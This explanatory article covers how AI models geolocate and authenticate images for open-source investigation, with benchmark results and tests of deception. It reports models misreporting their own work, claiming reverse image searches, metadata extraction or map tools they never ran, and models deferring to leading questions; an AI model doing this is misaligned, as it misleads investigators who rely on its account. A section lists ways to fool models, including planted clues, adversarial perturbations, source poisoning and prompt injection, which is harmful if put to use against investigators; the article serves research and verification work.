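# How AI-assisted geolocation and open-source investigation can be deceived

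## How images are located and verified, and where AI models enter the work

Open-source investigation (OSINT) establishes facts from publicly available material such as photos, videos, maps, satellite images, and social media posts. Much of it involves working out where a single picture was taken (geolocation), when it was taken (chronolocation), and whether the file is a genuine, unaltered record of what was in front of a camera (authenticity).

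Independent groups such as Bellingcat, Forensic Architecture and Airwars pioneered the methods for locating and verifying images. They became prominent around the Arab Spring of 2011 and during the Syrian civil war, when reporting on the ground grew too dangerous, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can’t Trust Our Eyes*. Large newspapers and broadcasters later built their own teams. Many of these investigators now also query vision-language models, AI models that take images and text as input and answer in text. Someone trying to mislead an investigation can therefore try to fool the model, the investigator, or both.

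### One verification, step by step

Suppose a newsroom finds a thirty-second clip of a burning apartment block on Telegram. The caption gives yesterday's date and the name of a city at war.

To find the earliest copy of a clip, an investigator usually takes still frames from it and runs a reverse image search, which finds earlier copies of an image by matching its visual features. If a clip captioned as a recent fire turns up in a post from three years ago, the caption is false and the job is mostly done. If the search finds nothing older, an earlier copy may still exist. The UN human rights office's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* recommends the phrase "first copy found online", since the original may have disappeared, or may have circulated by email or in private groups before anyone posted it.

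Investigators also examine the source: whether the account's other posts suggest that its owner is in that country, who pays them, and whom they support. A checklist from the verification project First Draft (2017) treats a very new account as a weakness, because it leaves little evidence of the uploader's movements or motives. The file may carry metadata, such as the recording time or coordinates, but platforms often strip or replace it when they process an upload. Baydoun notes in *Geolocating White Phosphorus Plumes with Open Source Tools* that a war photo has typically lost its caption, timestamp and metadata by the time it reaches a phone.

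Baydoun describes geolocation as narrowing, matching and confirming. An easy case takes minutes. In one from the Verification Handbook, an investigator placed a video of a tank in Tiji, Libya, by looking at a satellite map, which showed one major road through the town and a mosque beside it. For a drone strike in Kharkiv in September 2025, BBC Verify matched the surrounding buildings to Google Earth and Street View. At this stage, the caption is only a working assumption. For example, Baydoun cites a series of agency photos of smoke over south Lebanon, filed from "Misgav Am", an Israeli kibbutz. He takes the name to mean the surrounding district, because the photographer could have stood anywhere around the kibbutz and agencies sometimes get locations wrong.

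(The map can be wrong too, and on purpose. Strick (2026), in *OSINT Field Notes #13*, describes a Russian military facility near St Petersburg that lay hidden on Yandex Maps under copied squares of fake trees. Other providers' satellite images still showed the buildings.)

Investigators date footage by ruling out times when it could not have been filmed. Columbia Journalism Review's *A master class in how to verify a video using digital tools* describes how BBC Africa dated a video of soldiers shooting people. Satellite images show that the walls of one building in the video did not yet exist in November 2014, so the killing came later. Another building in the video was demolished some time after February 2016, so the killing came before the demolition. The soldiers' shadows helped to narrow the range. Weather can settle a claim faster. ABC News checked a Russian video that purported to show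 tanks just outside Kyiv, and found that the tanks were covered in snow although it was a sunny day in Kyiv.

The remaining step is to corroborate the clip with outside evidence, such as a second video from another angle, or information from a hospital or a reporter who went there. ABC's verification team can confirm the location of a strike, but it wants matching reports from the ground before it states what the footage shows.

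Finally, the investigator writes up the work so that a stranger can repeat it. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, says the usual format shows the footage next to a satellite view, with coloured boxes around the features that match. OHCHR asks investigators to log their search terms and assumptions, and to store a hash of each file, a short code computed from its contents that shows whether anyone has changed it since. Baydoun warns against ever publishing a photographer's position in an active war zone or the location of a civilian's house.

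These methods can fail even when experts use them. Columbia Journalism Review reports that after the October 2023 explosion at Gaza's Al-Ahli hospital, visual investigations by major newsrooms and independent groups sometimes contradicted one another, and corrections and editors' notes followed.

### What a model does with a picture

People most readily use AI models to narrow a location from "somewhere on Earth" to a country, a city, perhaps a street. They also ask models when a picture was taken and whether it is real. Bellingcat's founder Eliot Higgins, quoted in Willison (2025), compared the change to swapping a hand whisk for an electric one, with the result still needing a check at the end. Research has also focused more on the earlier steps than on checking the results. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues,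 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found that collection and analysis had received plenty of attention, while verification and reporting had not. It also found that researchers had tested agentic systems, which choose their own tools and steps, only under benign conditions, with nobody trying to fool them.

Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) tested seven chatbots by giving them press photographs and asking for the place, date and photographer. One photo showed people walking through flooded streets in Valencia, Spain. Perplexity first listed visual clues, including a licence plate in a format that suggested Spain, stucco walls with stone trim in a southern European style, and muddy brown water. It turned those clues into search terms, read the results, searched again with better terms, and correctly identified the flood, the date and the photographer.

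This is a different operation from reverse image search. A tool like TinEye or Google's image search reduces a picture to a digital fingerprint of colours, shapes and textures, and looks for the same fingerprint in its database. The chatbots mostly described the picture to themselves in words and searched for the words. Lots of pictures fit the same words. One model took a photo of a wrecked house in Morocco, after the 2023 earthquake, for a photo of shelling in Ukraine, since "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" describes both. (The line has blurred a bit since. GPT-5 already seemed to run real reverse image searches in that test, though only now and then.)

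The word-based method does have a large advantage in that it works on pictures with no earlier copy. If someone took a photo ten minutes ago, reverse image search won't find a match, but a model can still read the blurry shop sign and recognise the trees.

An AI model can often locate a photo without searching for anything. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes this ability as emergent, meaning that it appears in models that nobody trained for geolocation. For *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), Anthropic's researchers asked models to locate social media photos from their own knowledge, without search, metadata or any other tools. Other systems do use tools. GeoVista, an open-source model covered by The Decoder, zooms in on parts of the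 image and searches the web before it answers.

With or without search, the model has to weigh each clue, and many errors come from weighing them badly. One photo in Anthropic's test showed a pub in Cape Town called the Stags Head, which the company's Mythos 5 model located correctly. Two weaker models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, got stuck on a more famous Stags Head in New Zealand. Sonnet answered Wellington, and Opus, after much confused reasoning, answered Melbourne. Early mistakes also tend to lead to others. Columbia Journalism Review found that once a chatbot had the location wrong, it often got the date and photographer wrong too.

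An investigator also can't rely on the model's explanation to learn what it did. In the same test, Microsoft's Copilot reported that it had extracted metadata from a screenshot that contained none and had run the picture through three reverse image search engines. It then attributed a photo of an earthquake in Myanmar to a "John Smith" at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. Such a write-up is worthless as the repeatable record that OHCHR asks for, even though it looks just like one.

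Researchers often score location guesses by median error, the distance from the true location within which half of a model's guesses fall. This is useful, but models with similar medians can differ in how often they get very close. In Anthropic's test, Sonnet 5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had nearly the same median error, 384 and 385 km, but Kimi placed 16.7% of the photos within a kilometre of the right spot and Sonnet only 9.9%. That share matters more than the median to someone trying to find a particular street. The median also doesn't show how far off the other half of the guesses are, and some could be on the wrong continent.

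### Who uses these tools

Newsrooms use AI models to geolocate images and test them as they go. The fact-checking desk of The Paper (澎湃新闻), a Chinese news outlet, tried six models and tools for *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026). Postma and Ramalho (2026) report in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* that Bellingcat is developing its own set of skills and tools for AI agents that geolocate photos. Three staff members of WITNESS, a group that helps people use video to document human rights abuses, write in the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt* that many investigators are being encouraged to add chatbots to their methods.

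Police forces buy specialised geolocation products. 404 Media's *Cops Are Buying ‘GeoSpy’, an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds* used internal emails to show that the Los Angeles Police Department and the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office had bought access to GeoSpy and planned to use it in criminal investigations. By October the product had been renamed Raven and could do more. *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses* (Cox, 2026) reports that it can identify the home where someone took an indoor photo, apparently with data from sites such as Zillow and Airbnb.

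There is less public evidence on militaries. Anthropic designed its test around targeting, where analysts do use photos to narrow down a person's position, but the test measured what models could do and doesn't show that an army has used them this way. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *NGA, XVIII Airborne Corps successfully tests new AI tool* (2025) describes a field trial of AI on video and still images, which is a related but different task.

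### A real place does not make a genuine picture

Matching a video to a map establishes only that the video shows features of that place, not that a camera recorded the events in it. Investigators have long assumed that footage they can locate is more likely to be real, which was reasonable while recognisable streets were hard to fake.

WITNESS describes a case that remains unresolved. In June 2025 Iranian state media circulated a video, apparently filmed off a security-camera screen, of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tajrish, in the north of Tehran. The street is real and the strike is well documented. Fact-checkers matched the buildings, one investigator worked out exact coordinates, and some experts declared the video genuine. Others, who examined it with AI detection tools, found local blurring and motorcycles that moved oddly in the blast, and suspected AI manipulation. Both groups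 could be right about what they checked, because a manipulated video can still show a real place and event.

Edited photos are a bigger problem for geolocation than fully fabricated ones. If someone adds a crowd, a body or a burning car to a genuine photo of a square, every building still matches the satellite image. The better the geolocation, the more convincing the addition becomes. Old, genuine footage of the right street can also mislead when it is shared with a new date.

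### Where a deceiver can act

A model's answer to "where is this, and is it real?" depends on the picture, the question and whatever the model retrieves, and someone can tamper with each. In the list below, the examples that name ChatGPT or Gemini come from WITNESS's own trials, and the other two are hypothetical.

- The whole image. Someone generates a fake security-camera video of the Gaza border (a fabricated image, in the case of a still), and ChatGPT suggests which crossings it might show.
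- Details in the scene. Someone edits a photo of floods in Spain to add an Arabic street sign and military uniforms, and Gemini places it in Morocco. A misleading detail of this kind is a planted clue.
- Pixel values. Someone computes tiny changes across a holiday photo, which friends don't notice, and the model names the wrong country. The technical term is an adversarial perturbation.
- Metadata and timestamps. Someone stamps a false date on an edited image of a building in Iraq that had already burned down, and Gemini finds that the shadows fit the time of day.
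- The wording of the question. A user tells Gemini that a photo of a missile strike in Kyiv reportedly shows the Los Angeles fires, and Gemini agrees.
- The web pages that a tool retrieves. Someone publishes a false report that ties a photo to the wrong town, and the model cites it as confirmation. This is source poisoning. If the page contains text that the model obeys as an instruction, it is prompt injection.

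Models also make mistakes when nobody is trying to deceive them. In the Valencia photo, one of the people in the flood wore a shirt with the words "Venice Beach". Grok combined that text with the European clues and concluded that the photo showed floods in Venice, Italy. The shirt misled Grok just as a planted clue would have, and a deceiver could learn from the error which details a model overweights.

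When a model misplaces an edited photo, the edit may have caused the error, or the model might have misplaced the original too. To find out, a researcher has to test the model on the unedited version as well. The Kyiv example includes a similar comparison, since Gemini identified the same photo correctly when asked a neutral question.

### Protection and deception use the same methods

Many people have good reason to want a geolocation model to fail. 404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use* raises the risk of stalking and reports that the public could use GeoSpy for months before its maker turned to marketing it to police. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?*, from a project funded by the UK AI Security Institute, lists covert surveillance, discriminatory policing and doxxing (publishing someone's private details to expose them) among the immediate risks. *Social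 Media Image Detection*, a study in West Point's repository, warns that adversaries could use these models on what US soldiers post online.

Much of the experimental research on altering photos so that a model can no longer locate them is meant to protect the people who posted them. But an alteration that hides a woman's home from a stalker can also hide the site of a massacre from an investigator.

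The two uses have different requirements, so a privacy experiment may not show how well a deception would work. A person hiding a home needs only a wrong answer from the model, while a propagandist usually needs it to name a particular wrong town, which is harder. The propagandist also has to get past an investigator who may look up the street sign or run a reverse image search, and an experiment that measures only the model's answer doesn't test this.

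## Tests on genuine photographs

To measure the effect of deception, researchers need to know how often models misplace photos that nobody has tampered with. This error rate has fallen a lot since 2025, but it still varies widely between models and depends on how close a guess has to be to count as right.

### Bellingcat's tests

In October 2026 Postma and Ramalho tested general-purpose models such as Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok, Mistral and Kimi, as well as the commercial service GeoSeer, and GeoCLIP, a specialised geolocation model that doesn't generate text. They gave each one 52 photos and asked for a single set of coordinates per photo. The photos had never appeared on the internet, so a model couldn't find a web page about them or draw on one from its training data.

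Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed more than half of the 52 photos within 25 km of the right spot, which is often close enough to name the city. Several models placed at least 10 within a kilometre. Postma and Ramalho conclude that no model came close to perfection at finding the exact spot, and that the work still needs people.

The models nearly always answered, though GeoSeer's fast mode refused four photos as "not suitable for geolocation" and Mistral Large 4 refused one for lack of information. Because the question asked for coordinates, wild guesses looked as precise as confident answers.

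Bellingcat began these tests in June 2025 with 25 of its staff's own holiday photos. OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best, and Google Lens, a reverse image search tool, beat most of the AI models. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reprints the results of the next round, from August 2025. For that round, Bellingcat dropped five photos that it had since published, and graded each answer from 0 to 10 for accuracy and detail. Google's AI Mode ranked first. OpenAI's new GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high. In its "Thinking" mode, GPT-5 picked the wrong country for a photo of a city street with skyscrapers behind it, though o4-mini-high had named the street.

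OpenAI had withdrawn o4-mini-high by then, so a newsroom that had tested the model in June and started to rely on it would have been getting worse answers by late August. Test results apply only to the version tested, and they go out of date quickly, whether later versions are better or worse.

### Two ways to score a guess

Bellingcat used two scores in 2026, and they reward different things. One comes from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players see a Street View scene and guess its location. The company doesn't publish its scoring rule, so Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023), in *PIGEON*, worked it out from the game. On the world map, a guess that is d kilometres off earns approximately

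score = 5000 × e^(−d/1492)

A perfect guess earns 5,000 points, and the score shrinks towards zero as the distance grows. The constant 1,492 is very large compared with a city, so the curve is almost flat near the top:

| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| 500 m | 4,998 |
| 5 km | 4,983 |
| 50 km | 4,835 |
| 200 km | 4,373 |
| 2,000 km | 1,309 |

A guess 5 km away scores only 15 points less than a guess 500 m away, a difference of 0.3% of the maximum score. This hardly matters in the game, but someone looking for the building in a video might have to search most of a town instead of a few streets.

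The other score, which Bellingcat calls the Mean Log Score, runs from 0 to 100 and uses a logarithmic scale. Cutting an error to a tenth earns the same credit at any distance, whether from 500 km to 50 km or from 5 km to 500 m. Under the GeoGuessr formula, the first improvement is worth about 1,260 points and the second is worth 15. A model can therefore get an excellent GeoGuessr score without ever finding the right street.

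The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. In November 2026 澎湃新闻 (The Paper) tried six tools on ten photos from colleagues' phones, each taken in a different country. ChatGPT had a median error of 0.39 km and placed six photos within a kilometre. But GeoSeer and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, earned more GeoGuessr points in total because they were more consistent across all ten photos, though less precise on most of them. With ten photos and one attempt each, the ranking could easily be luck, as The Paper acknowledges.

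### Are the models better than people?

Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that the best models were "approaching superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". Its evidence was a test on 6,000 geotagged photos from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. The researchers removed pictures that nobody could locate, such as extreme close-ups, and balanced the rest by continent. They then compared the models' median errors with those of GeoGuessr players:

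| | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| *Champion Division players (top 0.01%)* | 151 km | – |
| *Master Division players* | 174 km | – |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |
| *Gold Division players* | 1,714 km | – |

The players' figures come from 458 GeoGuessr matches in which Haas and colleagues pitted PIGEON, a specialised geolocation model, against people. No person tried to locate Anthropic's photos, and Anthropic acknowledges that the players' results are only a proxy. The players saw Street View scenes and could turn the camera and move around, while the models Anthropic tested got a single still photo of a subject chosen by a Flickr user.

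Being able to look around helps a lot. When Haas and colleagues gave a version of their model one view of each location instead of four, its median error rose from 61 km to 131 km. In this respect Anthropic's comparison is unfair to the models. But GeoGuessr makes the rounds harder as a match goes on, which pushes up the players' errors. PIGEON also did worse in those matches than on a random sample of locations. The published numbers aren't enough to tell which effect is larger.

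(Memory is another worry, since a model may have seen old Flickr photos in training. Anthropic ran an additional experiment on pictures from after the models' knowledge cutoff and got a similar spread of results, so memorised photos probably don't explain much.)

A model was already beating top players in 2023, when PIGEON had a lower error than Champion Division players and won all six games against one of the world's top professionals. On 5,000 Street View locations, it named the right country 92% of the time, with a median error of 44 km. It placed only 5.4% of them within a kilometre, so a model could beat the best players and still almost never find the street.

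*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a November test from Berkeley, gave 23 models 42 rounds from the finals of the 2023 and 2024 GeoGuessr world championships. The models could rotate, zoom and move through the same Street View scenes the finalists had played. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, and the better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770. By the formula above, single guesses with these scores would be 207 km and 70 km off.

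This comparison has its own flaws. Picking the better of two finalists every time inflates the human score. The humans also had a map to click on, while the models had to state coordinates from memory. But the humans had only a minute per round, while the models could take up to 40 steps. The researchers didn't test Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, the two models behind Anthropic's claim. Opus 4.8 did better, at 4,646 points, when it couldn't move. The researchers found that moving mostly used up the step budget.

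So the strongest models are at least close to champion GeoGuessr players at narrowing down a location, and may have passed them. But this shows little about how they compare with investigators, who can spend a day comparing roof lines with satellite images and aren't finished until the buildings match. Anthropic's table has no human figure for guesses within a kilometre. Even Mythos Preview came that close on fewer than a quarter of the photos, which fits Bellingcat's finding about exact spots. Mao and colleagues also found that accuracy fell for more precise locations when they asked for names instead of coordinates. The five best models at this task got the country right 82% to 89% of the time and the street 27% to 45% of the time, though the researchers asked for the street in only 11 cases.

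Average scores can also make a cautious model look bad. On 80 other locations in the Berkeley test, Grok 4.3 averaged only 1,547 points because it often gave no guess, which scored zero. When it did guess, it averaged 4,419. The scoring rule rewards any guess over none, so always guessing produces the highest average, even though an investigator would often prefer that the model abstain.

### Errors that are hard to predict

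Models can fail on photos that people find easy, so an investigator can't rely on a photo's apparent difficulty to know when to be careful. Before its test, 澎湃新闻 had its fact-checkers rate the ten photos by difficulty. They gave the easiest rating to a street scene beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles, with a legible bus stop sign and a landmark building. Gemini placed it in Japan, and the photo came seventh out of ten on the tools' combined scores. The tools did best on a photo from Spain that the fact-checkers had rated as middling, which all six placed to within a kilometre.

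Some errors are easier to explain because something in the scene suggested the wrong place. One of Bellingcat's 2025 photos showed a hotel on the beach at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Most of the older models got the country right, but many of them chose Scheveningen, a Dutch resort with a better-known Ferris wheel. That wheel stands on a pier, and the photo shows no pier. GPT-5's Thinking and Pro modes chose a beach in France. GIJN reports that only Google's AI Mode identified Noordwijk.

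The Stags Head pub in Cape Town similarly misled Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Both models read the name correctly but assumed it referred to the best-known of several pubs that share it. Opus's eventual answer, Melbourne, matched neither that pub nor the one in Cape Town. Mythos 5 weighed the name against the rest of the scene. Anthropic attributes the Mythos models' improvement over Opus to better world knowledge and vision, which should also make them less likely to be misled by such coincidences.

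Searching the web doesn't reliably fix such errors. When Mao and colleagues gave 13 models a search tool, seven improved on the championship rounds, but only four improved on the locations the researchers had picked. Kimi K2.5 nearly doubled its championship score, mainly because it stopped abstaining. Gemini 3.5 Flash used up its steps on searching and scored zero in all 42 rounds. The Paper warns that once a model has settled on the wrong candidate, further searches can easily turn up material that supports it. Many towns have a pier, a church and a main road, so a search for "pier" plus the name of the wrong town will often find something.

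### Explanations that cite tools the model never had

If a model's reasons were trustworthy, an investigator could check those instead of the answer. In *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) tested whether they are. They collected 800 written explanations from three expert GeoGuessr players, including the 2025 world champion, for 500 Street View scenes, and asked models to locate the same scenes and give their evidence. Another AI model then scored how well each model's explanation agreed with an expert's. The score, from 0 to 100, combines the share of the model's points that the expert also made with the share of the expert's points that the model covered.

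Two experts looking at the same scene often pick different clues, so even experts averaged only 57 when scored against each other. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 44. As a control, the researchers gave a language model the correct city and country but no picture and had it make up an explanation, which scored 18. Two small open-weight models that did see the picture, from the Llama and Qwen families, scored 24 and 22, so their explanations were hardly better than the made-up ones.

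Better explanations didn't reliably come with more correct answers either. GPT-4.1 named the correct country for 78% of the scenes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose explanations scored slightly lower, named it for 91%. The experts were right for between 90% and 97%.

The models in this test had no tools, but some of their explanations described using them, which Talreja and colleagues call "false tool use". Gemini 2.5 Pro placed a scene in a Ukrainian village and wrote that a Google Maps search had confirmed the exact location. The country was right. A Qwen model reported examining Google Earth and put an Australian scene in New Zealand. The researchers also found descriptions of signs and buildings that weren't in the picture, and real clues tied to the wrong country, as when Gemini attributed a roadside post in Czechia to Germany. The researchers think the models tend to jump to a conclusion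 and then write reasons for it.

These were mostly 2025 models, and current ones might score better. The researchers also checked their automatic judge against human grading, and the two agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.69). But in November 2026, 澎湃新闻 found that models still falsely claimed to have used map tools when recounting how they located a photo. ChatGPT later said it had not run the 3D terrain matching in Google Earth. The only good evidence that a tool ran is a log kept by the software around the model.

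The experts also relied on details that the models missed, such as distant snow poles, the length of the dashes in a road marking, and yellow and black stripes on the end of a bridge in Panama. The models mostly cited things that take up a large part of the picture. Talreja and colleagues suspect that small details get lost when the software shrinks an image before the model processes it. If so, a large misleading feature could outweigh several small accurate ones.

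### Genuine photos called fake

In a mid-2025 audit published by Columbia Journalism Review, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked seven chatbots whether photos were real as well as where they were taken. All ten press photos were genuine and widely published. A fact-checker could have traced any of them fairly quickly by following the links from a reverse image search.

Across 280 queries, only 14 answers (5%) gave the right location, date and photographer. GPT-5, the newest model in the audit, did best, at just over a quarter. The chatbots were better at locations than at dates, and worst at naming the photographer. Extra research modes made them answer more often, but not necessarily more accurately. The Venice Beach shirt that led Grok to place a photograph in Italy comes from this audit, as does Copilot's invented forensic report, which also cited a search of US Copyright Office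 records and an analysis of the sun's position.

All seven models labeled at least one of the genuine photos AI-generated. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, which won Bellingcat's first geolocation round that same summer, did so for six. Skill at locating pictures evidently didn't carry over to authenticating them, so later progress in geolocation is weak evidence that the false alarms have stopped.

GPT-5 used a plausible but flawed argument to dismiss a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza. It wrote that a thorough reverse search had not found the image at any reputable outlet or agency, and that a scene this striking would have appeared in press coverage. The picture had appeared in press coverage, so the search had either failed or never happened. The argument would be bad even after a proper search, because a genuine photo may be too new to have been published, and investigators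 have the least other evidence about such photos.

The verdicts were also inconsistent. Sometimes a chatbot labeled a downloaded photo AI-generated and a screenshot of it real, or the reverse. Someone with no technical skill could exploit this to discredit a genuine picture of an atrocity by asking several chatbots about several copies and posting only a "fake" verdict.

Because all ten photos were genuine, the audit measured only how often chatbots mistook real photos for fakes. A chatbot that answered "real" every time would have made no errors on that question, even though it would miss every fake.

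### When someone else picks the photo

The researchers in these tests chose photos to cover many countries and levels of difficulty, not to mislead a model. A deceiver with access to the same chatbot can show it a hundred pictures in an afternoon and post only the one that it confidently places in the wrong town. The model's median error of 37 km doesn't indicate how far off it will be on a picture selected this way. The deceiver doesn't need to edit the picture, because a genuine photo with a false caption is enough.

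A sign put into a scene on purpose could also be larger, clearer and better matched to the false location than the pub name or the shirt, which misled models by accident. Tests on untouched photos can't measure how much more often a planted sign would mislead a model, which is why experiments such as SIGNPOST-Bench use altered signs. Tests on untouched photos also don't measure whether an investigator would notice the error, or would dismiss their doubts because the explanation sounded confident.

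## Demonstrations with fabricated and edited images

Investigators and reporters have often shown chatbots pictures they knew were deceptive and published the answers. Most of these tests used one picture and one or two questions, so they show that a mistake can happen but not how often. Larger audits and counts of Grok's replies on X give some rates.

### Scenes that no camera recorded

Staff at WITNESS used an AI video generator to make a few seconds of grainy night footage of a desert border, labelled it "CCTV – Gaza Border", and gave it to ChatGPT. According to their Reuters Institute article, ChatGPT confidently suggested the Erez and Kerem Shalom crossings, which are at opposite ends of the Gaza Strip, and didn't detect that the footage was artificial. The video showed neither crossing, so the suggestions probably came from the label.

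BGR's *I Used Fake ChatGPT Images To Fool o3's Amazing Photo Location Capability* describes a more detailed test from April 2025. The reporter had ChatGPT generate a lifelike photo of skiers near the Matterhorn and then add a second, smaller Matterhorn on the right. A screenshot of the result carried no metadata from the original file. In new chats, the reporter asked OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini where the photo was taken and how they could tell. Both named the Matterhorn. After 34 seconds of reasoning, o3 also cited two neighbouring peaks, Dent Blanche and Weisshorn.

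The reporter then asked o3 to circle those two peaks. It spent almost six minutes zooming, cropping and searching the web for pictures of the area, and noted in its reasoning that it couldn't find some of the shapes it expected. It expressed some uncertainty but circled two peaks. The faster o4-mini drew its circles in 18 seconds. The reporter didn't ask either model whether the photo was fake, and neither suggested that it might be.

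"The Matterhorn" is a defensible answer, since the generated image imitates that mountain. The bigger error is that o3 cited peaks as evidence, failed to find them, and still treated the picture as real. A human investigator would have reason to question either the location or the photo if the skyline didn't match the map.

WITNESS also generated a "CCTV" image of Times Square with Google's Nano Banana. ChatGPT and Gemini both called it genuine, and described the Coca-Cola billboard and the staircase at the TKTS ticket booth. These details show only that the picture depicts Times Square, since an image generator can draw famous landmarks too. (WITNESS doesn't give the wording of its question, so it isn't clear whether the chatbots volunteered the verdict.)

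### Genuine photos with a few changes

WITNESS made the flood photo mentioned earlier from a news picture of a 2024 flood rescue in Spain. It added the Arabic sign and the uniforms, and removed the name of the Guardia Civil, a Spanish police force, from a rescuer's jacket. Gemini identified the scene as a rescue in Morocco after the earthquake of 8 September 2023 and didn't detect the editing.

ChatGPT gave a more cautious answer and didn't name a country. But it relied mostly on the sign and offered to search photo galleries of mudslides and flood rescues in Arabic-speaking countries. That search would have missed the original, which several news outlets had published as a photo of Spain.

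WITNESS made three changes at once, and one of them removed a true clue instead of adding a false one. The test therefore can't show which change misled Gemini. WITNESS also doesn't report what Gemini answered for the unedited photo.

In another test, WITNESS added snow and fog to a photo of the Sahara. Several models gave inconsistent or wrong locations, including Mongolia, which is a plausible guess for a photo of snow on sand. The models erred by treating the weather as real, though weather is one of the easier things to edit.

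### False timestamps

In July 2025 a fire destroyed a shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, and killed dozens of people. WITNESS edited a picture of the site to make the building appear intact, and added a security-camera timestamp of 10:45 on 15 October 2025. WITNESS asked Gemini when the photo was taken, and it answered that the shadows and street activity fitted 10:45 am. Shadows can help to confirm the time of day, but they couldn't rule out every date before the fire.

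WITNESS then asked whether the photo showed the building as it looks now. This time Gemini's answer mentioned the fire and the discrepancy. Gemini evidently had access to information about the fire but hadn't used it to check the date.

On 11 October 2025, WITNESS tried a subtler version, adding the previous day's date to a news photo of an explosion in Gaza. None of the tested models' answers mentioned that the date seemed inconsistent with reports of a ceasefire. This inconsistency didn't prove the image was fake, since ceasefires get broken. Later runs produced different and more accurate answers, possibly because more news coverage had appeared online or the companies had updated their models.

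Fabricated images with date stamps also appear outside tests. In October 2026, a time-stamped image circulated that purported to be surveillance footage from Texas politician James Talarico's house. Lead Stories' *Image Is NOT Real Time-Stamped Surveillance Camera Footage From James Talarico's House* (2026) identifies it as AI-generated.

### Leading questions

WITNESS's best-controlled test used the Kyiv photo and changed only the question. Gemini identified the place correctly after a neutral question, but after a leading one it called the picture a "very recognisable photo" of a recent major incident in Los Angeles. However, WITNESS reports only one answer to each question, and chatbots sometimes give different answers to the same question.

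The language of a question can also change the answer. *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026), by ASL19, the group behind the Persian-language fact-checking site Factnameh, covers the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. X users asked Grok about an AI-generated video of missiles falling like rain. In English, Grok described it as real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a specific date, but in Arabic it said the video was unrelated to Iran and linked it to Gaza.

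Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told ASL19 that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the wording of the question. He recommends narrow requests, such as asking it to read any visible text or list what is too blurry to identify. He advises against asking "Is this real?" because this pushes the model to guess at things the image doesn't show.

In the desert and Matterhorn tests, the models gave locations without addressing whether the images were authentic. Investigators could ask about authenticity, but this only helps if the model can tell.

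### Asking whether the picture is real

On 1 November 2025 a man stabbed passengers on a train that then stopped at Huntingdon, in England. Soon afterwards, social media users shared an AI-generated image of an injured man lying in a carriage. The lettering on the emergency workers' backs was garbled, and the seats didn't match the real train. Someone on X asked Grok directly whether the image was AI-generated. As Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train attack* (2025) recounts, Grok answered that it "appears to be a genuine photo" and that it matched eyewitness accounts. It stood by this when a user objected that ChatGPT had called the image AI-generated, though it later conceded the point to someone else. (WITNESS cites this case too, but misdates it to early 2025.)

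Full Fact also ran the image through Google Lens several times. The AI summary above the search results variously identified it as:

- a scene from the real stabbing
- a still from a BBC report, with a link to an article that didn't contain it
- a promotional picture for a television drama
- a police training exercise

Google Lens had shown the same instability with video a few months earlier. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* describes a test of two frames taken moments apart from the same video game clip. Lens described one as an air defence system intercepting projectiles and the other as a SpaceX rocket launch.

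An AI tool can also support a false location by wrongly judging an image to be authentic. Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker facing corruption charges, had disappeared, and a fabricated image appeared to show him in Portugal. People trying to find him asked Google's AI Mode whether the image was real. According to RNZ (2025), it wrongly identified the image as authentic.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, ran a larger test, published in January 2026. Its analysts made 20 videos of false news stories with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and removed Sora's visible watermark. They uploaded each video to three chatbots and asked whether it was real and, separately, whether it was AI-generated. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, report how often the chatbots failed to identify the videos as AI-generated:

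| | Watermark removed | Watermark visible |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% |

Asking the chatbots directly whether a video was AI-generated didn't help much unless it had a visible watermark. Grok still attributed one watermarked clip to "Sora News", which doesn't exist. Shown a fake video of a six-year-old being arrested, ChatGPT and Gemini both told the analysts that the arrest happened at the US–Mexico border and that news sources supported this.

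NewsGuard counted a refusal to answer as a failure, so its percentages aren't purely rates of false assurance. It also used no genuine videos, so it couldn't count false alarms.

OpenAI told Chomnalez and Marchl that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated. ChatGPT itself disclosed this in only 2.5% of the tests.

Gemini did recognise all five images NewsGuard made with Google's Nano Banana Pro, even without the visible watermark. Google pointed to SynthID, an invisible mark that it adds to images from its own generators and that the Gemini app can read. Gemini might therefore now catch a fake like WITNESS's Times Square image, but SynthID doesn't help with images from generators that don't add it.

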